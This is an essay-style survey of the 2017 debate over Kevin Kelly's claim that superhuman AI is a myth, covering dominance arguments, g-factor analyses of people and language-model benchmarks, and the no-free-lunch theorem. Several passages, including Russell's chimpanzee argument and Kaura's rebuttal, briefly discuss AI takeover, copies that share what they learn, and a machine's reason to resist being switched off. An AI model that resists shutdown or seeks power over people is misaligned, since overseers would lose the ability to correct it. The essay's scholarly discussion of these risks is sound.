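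Kelly saw the strangeness of these minds as their chief asset, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew the opposite conclusion from a similar range of minds. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), he reprinted the 2007 list and remarked that this taxonomy "is really just a list". He ended by warning that most possible minds would be inhuman and that putting them in charge of people would be dangerous.

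### The concessions, the asteroid and the cargo cult

Kelly concedes that AIs will "for sure" exceed people in many dimensions. Near the end of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* he writes that he could be wrong, that somebody might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", though he thinks it highly unlikely. This is hard to reconcile with his first counter-claim, because if "smarter than humans" had no meaning, a superhuman AI could not have a probability, however small. His considered view seems to be the weaker one that nobody has yet found a way to measure whether an AI is smarter than humans.

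He also agrees with the broader aims of OpenAI, then a small research organisation, and of others who worry about superhuman AI. He thinks people should build friendly AIs and work out how to give them values that match human ones. But he objects to letting the worry guide science and policy in general, and compares the worry to concern about an asteroid strike. A strike would be a catastrophe and its probability is above zero, so he thinks people should support the B612 Foundation, a non-profit that works to protect the Earth from asteroids, but that city planners shouldn't base their plans on that risk.

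The comparison makes the dispute partly one about money and attention, where compromise is possible. A weakness of the comparison is that decisions about the ordinary development of AI also affect the chance of superhuman AI, since companies were already spending billions of dollars to make AI more capable. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often large ones hit the Earth, and city planning and other human activities do not change these rates.

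The essay ends with the cargo cults that gave it its first title. Kelly describes Pacific islanders who saw aircraft bring goods during the Second World War and later prayed for the planes to return. He suggests that believers in superhuman AI may wait for its gifts in the same way for decades. The comparison fits Kurzweil, who was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to see the singularity, much better than it fits Bostrom, who thinks that a machine may kill everyone. Kelly covers that fear only with a brief mention of "super-slavery".

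### Who has to prove what

Kelly accepts that the five assumptions "might be true in the future", but he finds no evidence for them "to date" and therefore calls the belief religious. He does not apply this standard evenly. His experts had no way to measure intelligence, so they could not have detected exponential growth even if it was happening. Kelly nevertheless concluded that AI was "clearly not" improving exponentially, rather than that nobody knew. In 2008 he had written that people have "no idea" whether intelligence has limits. He was no better informed in 2017, but he now asked the other side for evidence that humans were not already at the maximum.

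Kelly's counter-claims are also forecasts. His claim that no single AI will outperform people at everything they do is a prediction about every machine anyone will ever build, and the calculators and search engines of 2017 are weak evidence for it.

It is natural to put the burden of proof on whoever predicts the catastrophe. People can imagine any number of disasters, and no society could prepare for every one that nobody has ruled out. Kelly had also argued, in his reply to Lanier, that people who act out of fear "do stupid things". On this view, Bostrom and Musk must show that the danger is real, and everyone else may carry on until they do.

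The opposite view is that when a mistake could be irreversible, the people who say there is nothing to worry about should have to prove it. The clearest evidence that a machine can outdo people at nearly everything would be such a machine, and by then it might be too late to prepare. UnHerd, a British opinion website, calls the threat existential because nobody knows what would happen if machines rapidly became far smarter and took over. Gates, whom NZ Herald quotes in an article about Kelly's optimism, said he did not understand why "some people are not concerned". In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten also expected the sceptics to make their case, and found their arguments unconvincing.

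Kelly's standard is too strict for deciding what to do. Ignorance alone is a poor reason for alarm, because people are ignorant about many things, but homeowners buy fire insurance without any evidence that their house will burn down. They need a rough idea of how often houses burn, and "highly unlikely" is too vague to give a similar estimate for extinction. There were about 7.5 billion people in 2017, so a one in a hundred chance of extinction would mean 75 million expected deaths, while a one in a million chance would mean 7,500. Either chance could be called highly unlikely, but the first would justify far more than a donation to a small foundation. Kelly never said which he had in mind. Because "existential" describes only the size of the loss, his critics should have estimated its probability too.

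### The first readers

The essay attracted attention quickly. Two days later, Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly*, an approving summary on the popular blog, called superhuman AI "bullshit" in its headline. Slashdot's *Wired Founding Editor Now Challenges 'The Myth of A Superhuman AI'* drew 284 comments, and readers were divided. Long Now, a foundation that Kelly co-founded, described the essay as widely shared. Among philosophers, Stiegler (2023) took up Kelly's picture of every form of life as a form of intelligence in his own account of what makes human intelligence artificial.

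The warmest praise came from Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who blogged for The New Atlantis. He said he was no great fan of Kelly's futurism but called this "a great essay". He thought Kelly had exposed the error of treating intelligence as a single thing. Dogs are very good at reading human behaviour and crows are good with tools, so Jacobs saw no point in asking which is more intelligent. He added his own worry that people who rank minds by intelligence may go on to rank their worth, as eugenicists did when they called for the forced sterilisation of people with low test scores.

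In a postscript, Jacobs acknowledged that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called g. He didn't think this undermined his argument, but said he would be happy to be corrected.

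## Replies on whether "smarter than humans" needs a single scale, from 2017

Kelly's first counter-claim, that intelligence has more than one dimension and "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless, drew the best-known replies. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, answered it on a university blog soon after the essay came out. Sam Harris, one of the believers Kelly had named, hosted Kelly on episode 84 of his podcast on 1 July 2017, where they discussed the nature of intelligence and the singularity. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a long rebuttal by a blogger, is mostly about trade-offs in the design of minds. Stuart Russell, who had been on the panel of nine with Harris, replied in 2019.

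Bostrom seems not to have published a direct reply, although Kelly had used his graph as the standard example of the mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, doesn't seem to have answered the essay either, although Kelly had attacked its scenario in 2008. The closest MIRI came was a reply to an essay by François Chollet, an AI engineer, that argued against the intelligence explosion.

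### Outperforming people without being "smarter"

Before turning to dimensions, Felten argued in a post for Princeton CITP that superintelligence could exist even if all five assumptions were false and all five counter-claims true. It "only needs to outperform us", he wrote, and doesn't have to be human, like us, or without limit.

Several of the claims on Kelly's list could be true without ruling out a superhuman AI. A high cost of copying human thought in silicon would not prevent a machine of some other design. Limits to intelligence would not rule out superhuman AI if they were far above the human level. A large collection of specialised programs could outperform people at everything even if none of the programs had a general-purpose mind. A machine could also be superintelligent even if slow experiments held back its discoveries.

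Kelly's first counter-claim is harder to grant because it calls "smarter than humans" meaningless, which Felten himself rejects. But Felten's general point holds even for this claim. Someone can give a machine and a group of people the same thousand jobs and count how often the machine does better, without asking which is smarter. A machine that does much better at nearly all of them is a superintelligence, whatever "smarter" means.

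This logical point shows that Kelly's five statements don't rule out superintelligence, which matters because he called the idea a myth, but it gives no reason to expect superintelligence. Felten did think that machines would almost certainly surpass human intelligence eventually, and quite possibly within his readers' lifetimes, although he also said that the singularity was not imminent. His post offers very little argument for either forecast.

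### The centre fielder and dominance

Felten split Kelly's first counter-claim into two parts. He had no firm opinion on whether human intelligence has one dimension or many, and he thought the answer might be different for machines. AI researchers had so far mostly built separate solutions to separate problems, and it was an open question whether anyone would unify them. But he was sure that Kelly's conclusion did not follow, because "smarter than humans" could still mean something even if intelligence had many dimensions.

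Felten's example was the centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, so nobody has to combine them into one number to see that all of these players are vastly better at the job than he is.

Mathematicians call this relation dominance. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every skill compared and better at one or more. The scores below are invented.

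| | Arithmetic | Memory for places | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Mind B | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Mind C | 7 | 3 | 6 |

A dominates B because it ties on memory and scores higher on the other two skills. It also dominates C. B and C can't be ranked this way, because B has the better memory and C is better at arithmetic and writing. Ranking them requires deciding how much each skill counts, and different weights could reverse the order. Ranking A above both requires no weights. That ranking depends only on who does better in each column, so it would stay the same if the memory scores ran from 0 to 1,000.

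A machine can be smarter than each of two people even if nobody can say which of the two is smarter. This argument, made in 2017 without new evidence about AI, refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly was right that there may be no correct way to rank a parrot and a dolphin, but it doesn't follow that no two minds can be ranked.

The dominance argument does not refute Kelly's prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better". But that prediction makes sense only if a machine could in principle do everything better, so Kelly concedes most of Felten's point by making it. The prediction is also easier to defend than the claim that "smarter than humans" is "meaningless", because a single skill in which people stay ahead is enough to rule out dominance.

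How hard it is for a machine to beat people at every skill depends on how closely success at one skill is tied to success at the others. Suppose a machine has a 99 per cent chance of beating people at any one skill. If success at one skill has no bearing on success at another, its chance of beating them at all of 100 skills is about 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100), and its chance for 500 skills is less than 1 per cent. If success at one skill guarantees success at the rest, the chance stays at 99 per cent however many skills there are.

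Felten expected a long period in which machines would be better at some things and people at others, and he pointed out that this had already been true for years. He thought that if intelligence stayed multidimensional, machines would overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than on a single date.

### A parody about size

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), the joke people most often set against Kelly's argument, gives seven mock proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. It is dated 1 April 2017, more than three weeks before Kelly published his essay, and does not cite him, so it can't be a reply to the essay. But Kelly had been making similar claims in print since at least 2015, and the jokes fit those claims well. At least three of the paper's nine authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity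 Institute, which Bostrom directed, so the paper is also the closest thing to an answer from his circle.

The second mock proof is the one that resembles Kelly's first counter-claim. According to this proof, "human-level largeness" could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures and no agreement on which is right. Any future machine would therefore be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, so talk of larger-than-human machines is "not even wrong". The paper concedes in a footnote that some existing systems, such as lamp posts, exceed human size in narrow dimensions.

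Other proofs parody related arguments. According to one proof, humans already have "universal largeness", because a person can always stand on a chair or put on a thick sweater. According to another, a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone.

The paper jokingly uses an argument's reasoning to reach a conclusion that everyone knows is false. Container ships exist, so the reasoning must be wrong somewhere, but the paper doesn't explain where. Dominance explains the error. A container ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so we can call it larger without choosing between these measures.

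One weakness of the comparison is that size is easy to increase in every direction at once, and anyone can check the result with a tape measure. Kelly's maxim about trade-offs implies that minds are different, and a joke about ships can't refute that. The parody is effective against his claim that "smarter than humans" is "meaningless", but not against much else in his argument.

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter essay from around July 2025, quotes the parody at length and adds a better comparison. A growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee at some point, even though it is hard to name the exact day. Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, makes a similar point in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He writes that the arguments for an intelligence explosion need intelligence to exist only "in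 the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". That is enough to make "smarter than humans" meaningful, but Bostrom's formula needs much more, because it treats intelligence as a quantity with a rate of increase.

"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" is a joke, but its last footnote is almost serious. The footnote explains why the paper tries to prove such machines impossible rather than merely unlikely to appear soon. Many of the academics who worry about these machines already accept that they are unlikely soon, but think distant or improbable dangers are worth preparing for, just as people wear seatbelts. Kelly's comparison with asteroids shows that he also accepted, in principle, that such dangers are worth preparing for.

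### Which skills count

A commenter on Felten's post mostly agreed with him but thought the baseball example begged the question. People know fairly well which skills make up centre fielding and can objectively compare a professional's skills with Felten's, but the commenter asked whether anyone understands intelligence that well. The commenter also suspected that if machine intelligence works differently from human intelligence, the word "intelligence" has two meanings, and those who proclaim machines superior are changing the rules.

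No one has a complete list of the components of intelligence, which is a good objection to any attempt to prove that a machine surpasses people in every one. Another commenter thought there were infinitely many types of intelligence, including an emotional one that machines would never have, and nobody could check a machine against an infinite list.

The objection is weaker against comparisons of results. An employer who wants a contract translated can judge the translation without a theory of which mental skills went into it. A forecast of superintelligence is about work of this kind, which people can list and test even if they can't list the mental skills behind it. The two meanings of "intelligence" don't matter much here either, since the quality of the translation is the same under both.

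But somebody still has to decide which work matters, because a percentage doesn't show which tasks a machine fails at. A machine that beats people at 98 of 100 tasks either has nearly reached superintelligence or is missing something essential, depending on the other two. Failing only at folding laundry and judging perfume would hardly limit what it could do to people, but being unable to make a plan that lasts longer than a day would limit it a great deal.

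### Humans and chimpanzees

Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, avoided this difficulty by asking what it takes for one species to have power over another. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, he called Kelly "a remarkably perceptive technology commentator" and agreed with him up to a point. He accepted that humans can't be ranked strictly by intelligence, because some are better at spatial thinking and others at dealing with people, and that comparing AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with Google's search engine is "quite meaningless".

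Russell then gave Felten's answer, that a machine could exceed people in all the relevant dimensions, but called this a rather strong assumption and said he didn't need it. Chimpanzees, he wrote, probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and short-term memory is an important part of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" means nothing. Yet even with that advantage, chimpanzees survive only because humans let them, and humans have wiped out many other species.

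The argument has two uses. Like the parody, it shows that calling "smarter than humans" meaningless leads to absurdity. More importantly, it shows that a machine could endanger people without dominating them. This addresses Kelly's prediction that no machine will ever do everything better than people, which the point about dominance did not refute. The argument doesn't refute it either, but people could still end up in the position of the chimpanzees even if Kelly is right.

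The comparison with chimpanzees shows that some mixture of abilities is enough for control, but not that an advantage in individual intelligence is enough. Much of the human advantage comes from things that generations of people built up together, such as language, farming and weapons. One unarmed person in a forest doesn't control any chimpanzees. An AI might get the equivalent of a civilisation by running many copies of itself that share what they learn.

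Humans also differ from chimpanzees in a way that favours Kelly, who had counted on reprogramming machines. Chimpanzees didn't design people, couldn't test them first and can't reprogram them. Elsewhere in the article Russell replies, much as Bostrom does, that a machine has a reason to resist being switched off, but the chimpanzee argument has no bearing on that.

Scott Alexander reviewed Russell's book in *Book Review* (2020), on his blog at the time, Slate Star Codex. He quotes the whole passage about Kelly with approval and regrets only that Russell hadn't cited the paper on supersized machines. He is less fair to the other side, because he reduces such objections to the idea that maybe "there's no such thing as intelligence", while Kelly thought there were many kinds of intelligence.

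### What the apes could remember

Russell's premise about memory goes back to a well-known experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University published in 2007. Five numerals appeared briefly at random places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them. The subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers underneath. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80 per cent of the trials right whether the numerals had been visible for 650, 430 or only 210 milliseconds. University students did about as well at 650 milliseconds but got only around 40 per cent right at 210, when there was hardly any time to move the eyes.

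Ayumu was one unusual animal. His mother, Ai, who had learned numerals years before him, did get worse when the numerals were shown for less time. He had also practised the task far more than the students had. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised it reached Ayumu's level, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found that people with enough training could do at least as well as he did. These later studies are also tiny, but they remove most of the reason for thinking that chimpanzees have the better memory, so Russell was too confident when he wrote "probably" in 2019.

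Russell's argument doesn't depend on whether chimpanzees remember numerals better than humans. If they do, humans control them without dominating them, which is what he wanted to show. If they don't, humans may well be at least as good as chimpanzees at every mental skill anyone has tested. Then "smarter than a chimpanzee" has a clear meaning by dominance, which is no better for Kelly. Russell could also have used Kelly's own example of squirrels, which remember thousands of acorns but have no influence on whether people cut down the trees.

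### Whether abilities go together in people and animals

Russell's argument works whether or not mental abilities are related. But whether they are related affects how useful the word "smarter" is in ordinary cases, where neither mind is better at everything, and how likely a machine is to surpass humans in every ability at once.

In people the abilities are related, as Alan Jacobs acknowledged in the postscript to his praise of the essay. Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904. To calculate the common factor, g, psychologists find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the difference between people as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) states that g usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of it.

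Some arithmetic helps in reading such shares. In the simplest version of the method, if every pair among n tests has the same correlation r (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one), the largest factor accounts for

share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

One factor accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in five unrelated tests, because it can always account for one test. If the five tests all correlate at 0.5, it accounts for 60 per cent. A share of 40 to 60 per cent therefore reflects a moderate correlation, so someone who is excellent at one test is probably good at the next, but may well not be. Someone brilliant with figures may be unable to write a clear letter, for example. The common factor makes it reasonable to call one person smarter than another in general, but it doesn't place everyone on a single scale.

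Kelly allowed that animals might have some general intelligence but said "we have no measurement" of it. Evidence from animals was growing at the time. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, also from 2017, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the studies in which researchers gave many animals of one species a set of different tasks. They concluded that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. They also proposed further tests, warning that a statistical factor is not proof of it, particularly in primates. A bold or hungry animal, for example, might do better at every task for reasons that have little to do with thinking.

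Kelly was therefore a little too quick to say there was no measurement. But a factor found within one species can only rank mice as learners against other mice, not against parrots. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared primate species and reported in 2011 that those with more recorded tool use also tend to have more recorded innovation and learning from others. That supports a rough order among primates, which are close relatives with similar bodies. Nobody has a common set of tests for a list like Kelly's, which runs from an octopus to a blue whale, so his scepticism about ranking those animals still seems right.

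### One factor in AI benchmark scores

Kelly wrote that there were no good metrics for smartness in machines, which was true in 2017 because almost every AI system did only one kind of task. Once language models arrived, researchers could give hundreds of systems the same benchmark tests and analyse the scores as psychologists analyse people's test scores.

The common factor in these scores is generally larger than in people's. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that one factor accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75 per cent for 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research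 organisation Epoch AI, analyses the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for tracking progress. It reports that one factor accounts for about half the variance and that every benchmark counts positively towards it.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different benchmarks, models and statistical methods. A few similar tests will usually give a larger share than a wide collection. The 90 per cent result excludes MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, whose scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with those on a programming test. That low correlation may be due to chance, since the paper accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

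Researchers partly disagree about whether there is only one factor. Burnell and colleagues, in a 2023 study of 29 language models, found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so models that were good in one area tended to be good in the others. The same paper describes a later study that found a general factor accounting for 65.6 per cent of the variance, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports one general factor, with smaller correlations remaining between tests of similar content. Once the general factor was removed, two of its tests were negatively correlated, as models that did well at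 guessing how everyday situations continue did slightly worse at avoiding common false beliefs. Kelly expected trade-offs of this kind, but this one is small compared with the overall tendency of abilities to rise together.

Part of this pattern comes from mixing old models with new ones. Height and vocabulary both increase between the ages of four and fourteen, so they correlate strongly across children of mixed ages, but among ten-year-olds height is a poor guide to vocabulary. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the model rankings from 17 benchmarks, with 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds and 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind. Epoch AI also notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations for benchmarks that cover long periods. The common factor may therefore partly measure a model's release date.

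Newer models are better at nearly everything, which is important in itself for the dispute with Kelly. The benchmarks show that many abilities have improved together in the same systems. AI could instead have developed as Kelly expected, with each gain in one ability weakening another.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Companies choose what to train their models for, researchers write tests for what the models can nearly do, and both mostly focus on written questions with checkable answers. A factor drawn from these tests can't show how a model would do at tasks nobody has thought to test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes its 75 per cent figure as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes a set of more basic and distinct cognitive tasks as a remedy.

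The method also can't show where people belong on the scale, because the studies compare models with other models. Tests that are easy for a child but hard for every AI system fit badly on a line that runs from weak models to strong ones, as do tests that are hard for people but trivial for a computer. Researchers can now say roughly which of two language models is more capable, which is more than Kelly's experts could give him in 2017, but they can't use the same method to determine whether a model is smarter than a person.

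Even among AI models, Epoch's index shows their order more reliably than the distance between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model sets the size of the steps. This doesn't support Kelly's first counter-claim, because "smarter than" needs only an order, but it does weaken any statement that AI has become twice as intelligent.

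### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the University of California, Riverside philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, is the best recent defence of something close to Kelly's view. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list them or decide how much each one counts. They write that one scoring system might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally plausible system would give it a very different number.

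They also think "human-level" is a poor standard. People have kept changing what counts as human-level, as they did once computers could play chess well. It is also unclear how to add up strengths and weaknesses. The standard favours whatever humans happen to be good at, whereas one based on dolphins would count people's lack of echolocation as a weakness.

They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in strange ways, unlike the familiar human mix. A picture classifier may recognise objects very reliably and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think a mistake that no person would make proves only that the machine has a blind spot, as people do when optical illusions fool them. If intelligence were a single scale, the same mistake might prove that the machine was far below people. Similarly, a high IQ test score shows much less about a machine than about a person,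 because psychologists have observed the test's connection with wider abilities only in humans.

The paper is more careful than Kelly's essay. It doesn't call comparison meaningless, and it accepts that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. But it gives rather little weight to the common factor. It relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, while a long line of test results since Spearman suggests the opposite. The correlations also make the problem of the two scoring systems less serious. If a model that is better at mathematics is nearly always better at programming and science too, two systems that weight these subjects differently will give it different scores but usually agree on which of two models ranks higher.

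Chilson and Schwitzgebel share Kelly's main prediction. They think people will probably stay ahead of machines at some things for as long as the two have different basic designs. That doesn't follow from the difference in design alone. Suppose people score 40, 50 and 45 on three skills, and a machine scores 95, 55 and 80. The machine's pattern of strengths is very different from the human one, but it scores higher on every skill. A different design is a good reason to expect different strengths, but a much weaker reason to expect that people will always stay ahead at something.

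The prediction wouldn't be very comforting even if it came true. The paper builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AIs that are far above people in some ways and below them in others. She warns that people might be caught off guard if they wait for a machine that acts just like a human as a sign that superintelligence is near. A commenter on the newsletter essay that quotes the parody thought that even very skilled AIs would still do some things that look incredibly dumb, and would learn to avoid situations that expose their weaknesses, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. The commenter still saw a risk to humanity, but expected it to look weirder than most descriptions of it.

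## The dispute over general-purpose minds, from 2017

In his second counter-claim, Kelly argued that humans have one specialised kind of mind and that, because of trade-offs, specialists will outperform a machine that does everything. He therefore predicted that people would always stay ahead of machines at something, and he saw no evidence that anyone could build an intelligence that "maximizes all modes of thinking".

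If human minds are specialised, as Kelly argues, then a specialised mind was enough for humans to take over the planet, and a machine could also be dangerous without being general. Kelly also places the human mind in a corner of the space of possible minds, which helps his opponents a little because it leaves a lot of room for better minds elsewhere.

Kelly also takes "general" to mean equally suited to every possible kind of thinking, a very high standard that hardly anyone had claimed the human mind meets. In the ordinary sense, a general-purpose mind can learn to do well across a very wide range of tasks. Human minds fit that description, since people learn to farm, fly aircraft and prove theorems.

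In his argument about machines, Kelly compares a general machine with specialised ones, but the forecasts he was attacking concern how it compares with people. Suppose people score 50 on each of ten tasks, the best specialised program for each task scores 95, and a general machine scores 80 on all ten. The general machine outperforms people on every task, even though it loses to a specialised program each time, as Kelly predicts.

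### Hoel and the no-free-lunch theorem

Kelly offered his maxim about trade-offs without proof. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, tried to prove it in a July 2017 essay on a personal blog that no longer exists. He has since revised the essay, and the version now in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, discusses a more recent article by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and ends with a note on later progress in AI.

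Hoel thought most of Kelly's objections came from one choice about how to picture intelligence. Believers in superintelligence picture a dial that runs from a rock to something like a god. Hoel preferred to think of intelligence as adaptation to a small niche within an enormous space of possible problems. He supported this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

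The theorem is about search. There is a finite set of points, and a function f assigns each point a value from another finite set. A search method looks at one point at a time, never at the same point twice, and may use the values it has already seen to choose where to look next. Take any two such methods, a₁ and a₂, and any sequence of values y₁ to yₘ that a search might turn up in m looks. Then

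Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a₁) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a₂)

where P is the probability of seeing that sequence and each sum runs over every possible function f. Over all functions together, the two methods meet any given sequence of values equally often. Any score that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for both.

In a small example, three points, A, B and C, are each worth 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. One method checks A, then B, then C, and the other checks them in reverse. If there is no 1, the table counts three looks.

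| Values at A, B, C | Looks, starting from A | Looks, starting from C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The methods do very differently on particular functions, but their averages over all eight are equal. If the three points lie on a slope, so that the values never fall from A to C, only four of the eight functions are possible (000, 001, 011 and 111). On these, starting from C takes 1.5 looks on average, and starting from A takes 2.25. Starting from C is worse on the other four functions, averaging 2 looks against 1.25, but the slope rules those functions out.

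The theorem gives every function the same weight, which would make learning impossible. Once a search has found a 0 at A, exactly half of the functions still possible have a 1 at B, so the result at A doesn't help predict the result at B. Real problems don't give every function the same weight. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take about 10³⁰ forms, and nearly all of them are random speckle. A program that is good at recognising faces in such pictures must do worse on speckle, which nobody wants it to recognise.

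The theorem gives people, lizards and specialised programs the same average performance, so if it settled questions about real minds, it would rule out any difference in general ability between them. A reader commented under Hoel's essay that the theorem doesn't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader accepted that there may be a boundary beyond which any gain in one skill means a loss in another, but thought humans could be a long way from it.

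Hoel wrote that he did not want to rely directly on the theorem, because it covers all possibilities without weighing how likely each one is. He instead proposed a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that applies to evolution, learning and engineering. This is reasonable, but nobody has proved the broader principle, so it needs its own evidence.

The theorem also fits badly with his definition of intelligence. He took the definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who add up a system's performance on all possible problems and give simple problems more weight. When the weights are unequal, the averages don't have to match. For example, if the four slope functions in the table count double, starting from C takes 1.67 looks on average and starting from A takes 1.92.

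For evidence, Hoel compared a superintelligence with an organism that is the fittest in every environment at once. Such an organism would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He also described work by Julian Togelius, who studies AI through computer games, and said that no simple game-playing program in that work did well across a range of games. He added that a neural network trained for one task usually did badly at another.

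The comparison with organisms has the same flaw as Kelly's argument, since it compares the generalist with the best specialist in every field. Hoel defined superintelligence by comparison with humans, who would seem like children or ants beside it. But he then called it impossible for a system to "perform all functions perfectly", which is much more than his definition requires.

Hoel's evidence from neural networks was good in 2017 but is much weaker now. In his closing note, he acknowledges that single systems can now do very well at many tasks without switching between separate modules, and he expects "human-equivalent" general AI within his lifetime. He therefore gives up most of Kelly's claim that AIs will not have general-purpose minds. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, so he keeps the claim that nothing will be far more intelligent than people.

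### The rebuttal about organic brains

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* is a reply to Kelly and Hoel by a blogger whom a reader addresses as Kaura, written some time after Hoel's essay of July 2017. Kaura did not confidently believe in AI doom and described sitting on an "increasingly uncomfortable fence".

Kaura began the rebuttal by conceding many points, including that intelligence can't be infinite, that there is little evidence for exponential improvement, and that silicon may be an inefficient material for human-style thinking. The most important concession was that neither humans nor AIs can be perfectly general and that nobody can optimise everything. Kaura disagreed with Kelly and Hoel about how general a mind can become before trade-offs seriously limit it. Kelly and Hoel seemed to assume that humans are already close to that point, and Kaura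 thought they had given no good reason to believe it.

Kaura's main evidence was that human abilities tend to rise together. According to the rebuttal, Hoel had described mental abilities as sliders, mostly linked so that raising one lowers others, and had cited savants, people with one extraordinary skill and serious difficulties elsewhere. The revised essay mentions neither sliders nor savants. Kaura replied that such imbalances appear only at the extremes, and that some savants have no notable deficits accompanying their gift. Such people would be hard to explain if thinking necessarily involved these trade-offs.

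The correlation is real, but it proves less than Kaura suggested, because it could exist even if there are trade-offs between abilities. Expensive cars are usually both faster and more comfortable than cheap ones, although an engineer with a fixed budget has to choose between speed and comfort. In the same way, people may differ in some general advantage that lifts all their abilities, even if each brain has trade-offs in how it uses its resources. The correlation does show that differences in total resources can matter more than these trade-offs, and the makers of an AI can increase its resources.

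Kaura also argued that a machine's trade-offs could be temporary. If a good memory gets in the way of creativity, a person is stuck with the balance they were born with, but a machine might turn one down while it uses the other. Human brains also use much of their capacity for things an AI could do without. They have to keep a body alive, and they evolved to win friends and mates in small groups, where being likeable may help more than being right.

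Kaura's most important point is that only some skills give power, which is close to the point Russell later made with chimpanzees. To be dangerous, an AI needs to be better than people at predicting and influencing the world, but it can be hopeless at everything else. So the danger remains even if Kelly's maxim is entirely true. The weakness is that Kaura couldn't list the skills that matter, and admitted that nobody knows very well which ones they are. If they include most of what people can do, a dangerous AI will need to be quite general.

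Hoel also argued that specialists would outcompete any generalist, and he saw this already happening as narrow programs replaced people. Kaura answered that somebody would have to build the right specialists to keep a hostile generalist in check. People might not know which ones they needed, since they might not understand what the generalist was planning, and it would also be better than they were at building specialists. Kaura's answer is plausible for a machine already far more capable than people, but weaker for one only slightly more capable, because its opponents would have had years to build their own tools.

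### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the ability to learn

François Chollet attacked the idea of general intelligence more directly in late November 2017, in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes the essay's summary that intelligence is situational and "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Chollet saw the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, the surroundings, other people and culture.

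One of his reasons, quoted by Mind Matters (2018), a website about natural and artificial intelligence, is that the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. A human mind needs these to start controlling a human body. This supports Kelly's view that the human mind is adapted to a particular life. But these expectations don't determine how far a mind can go, and people who have them have learned to fly helicopters.

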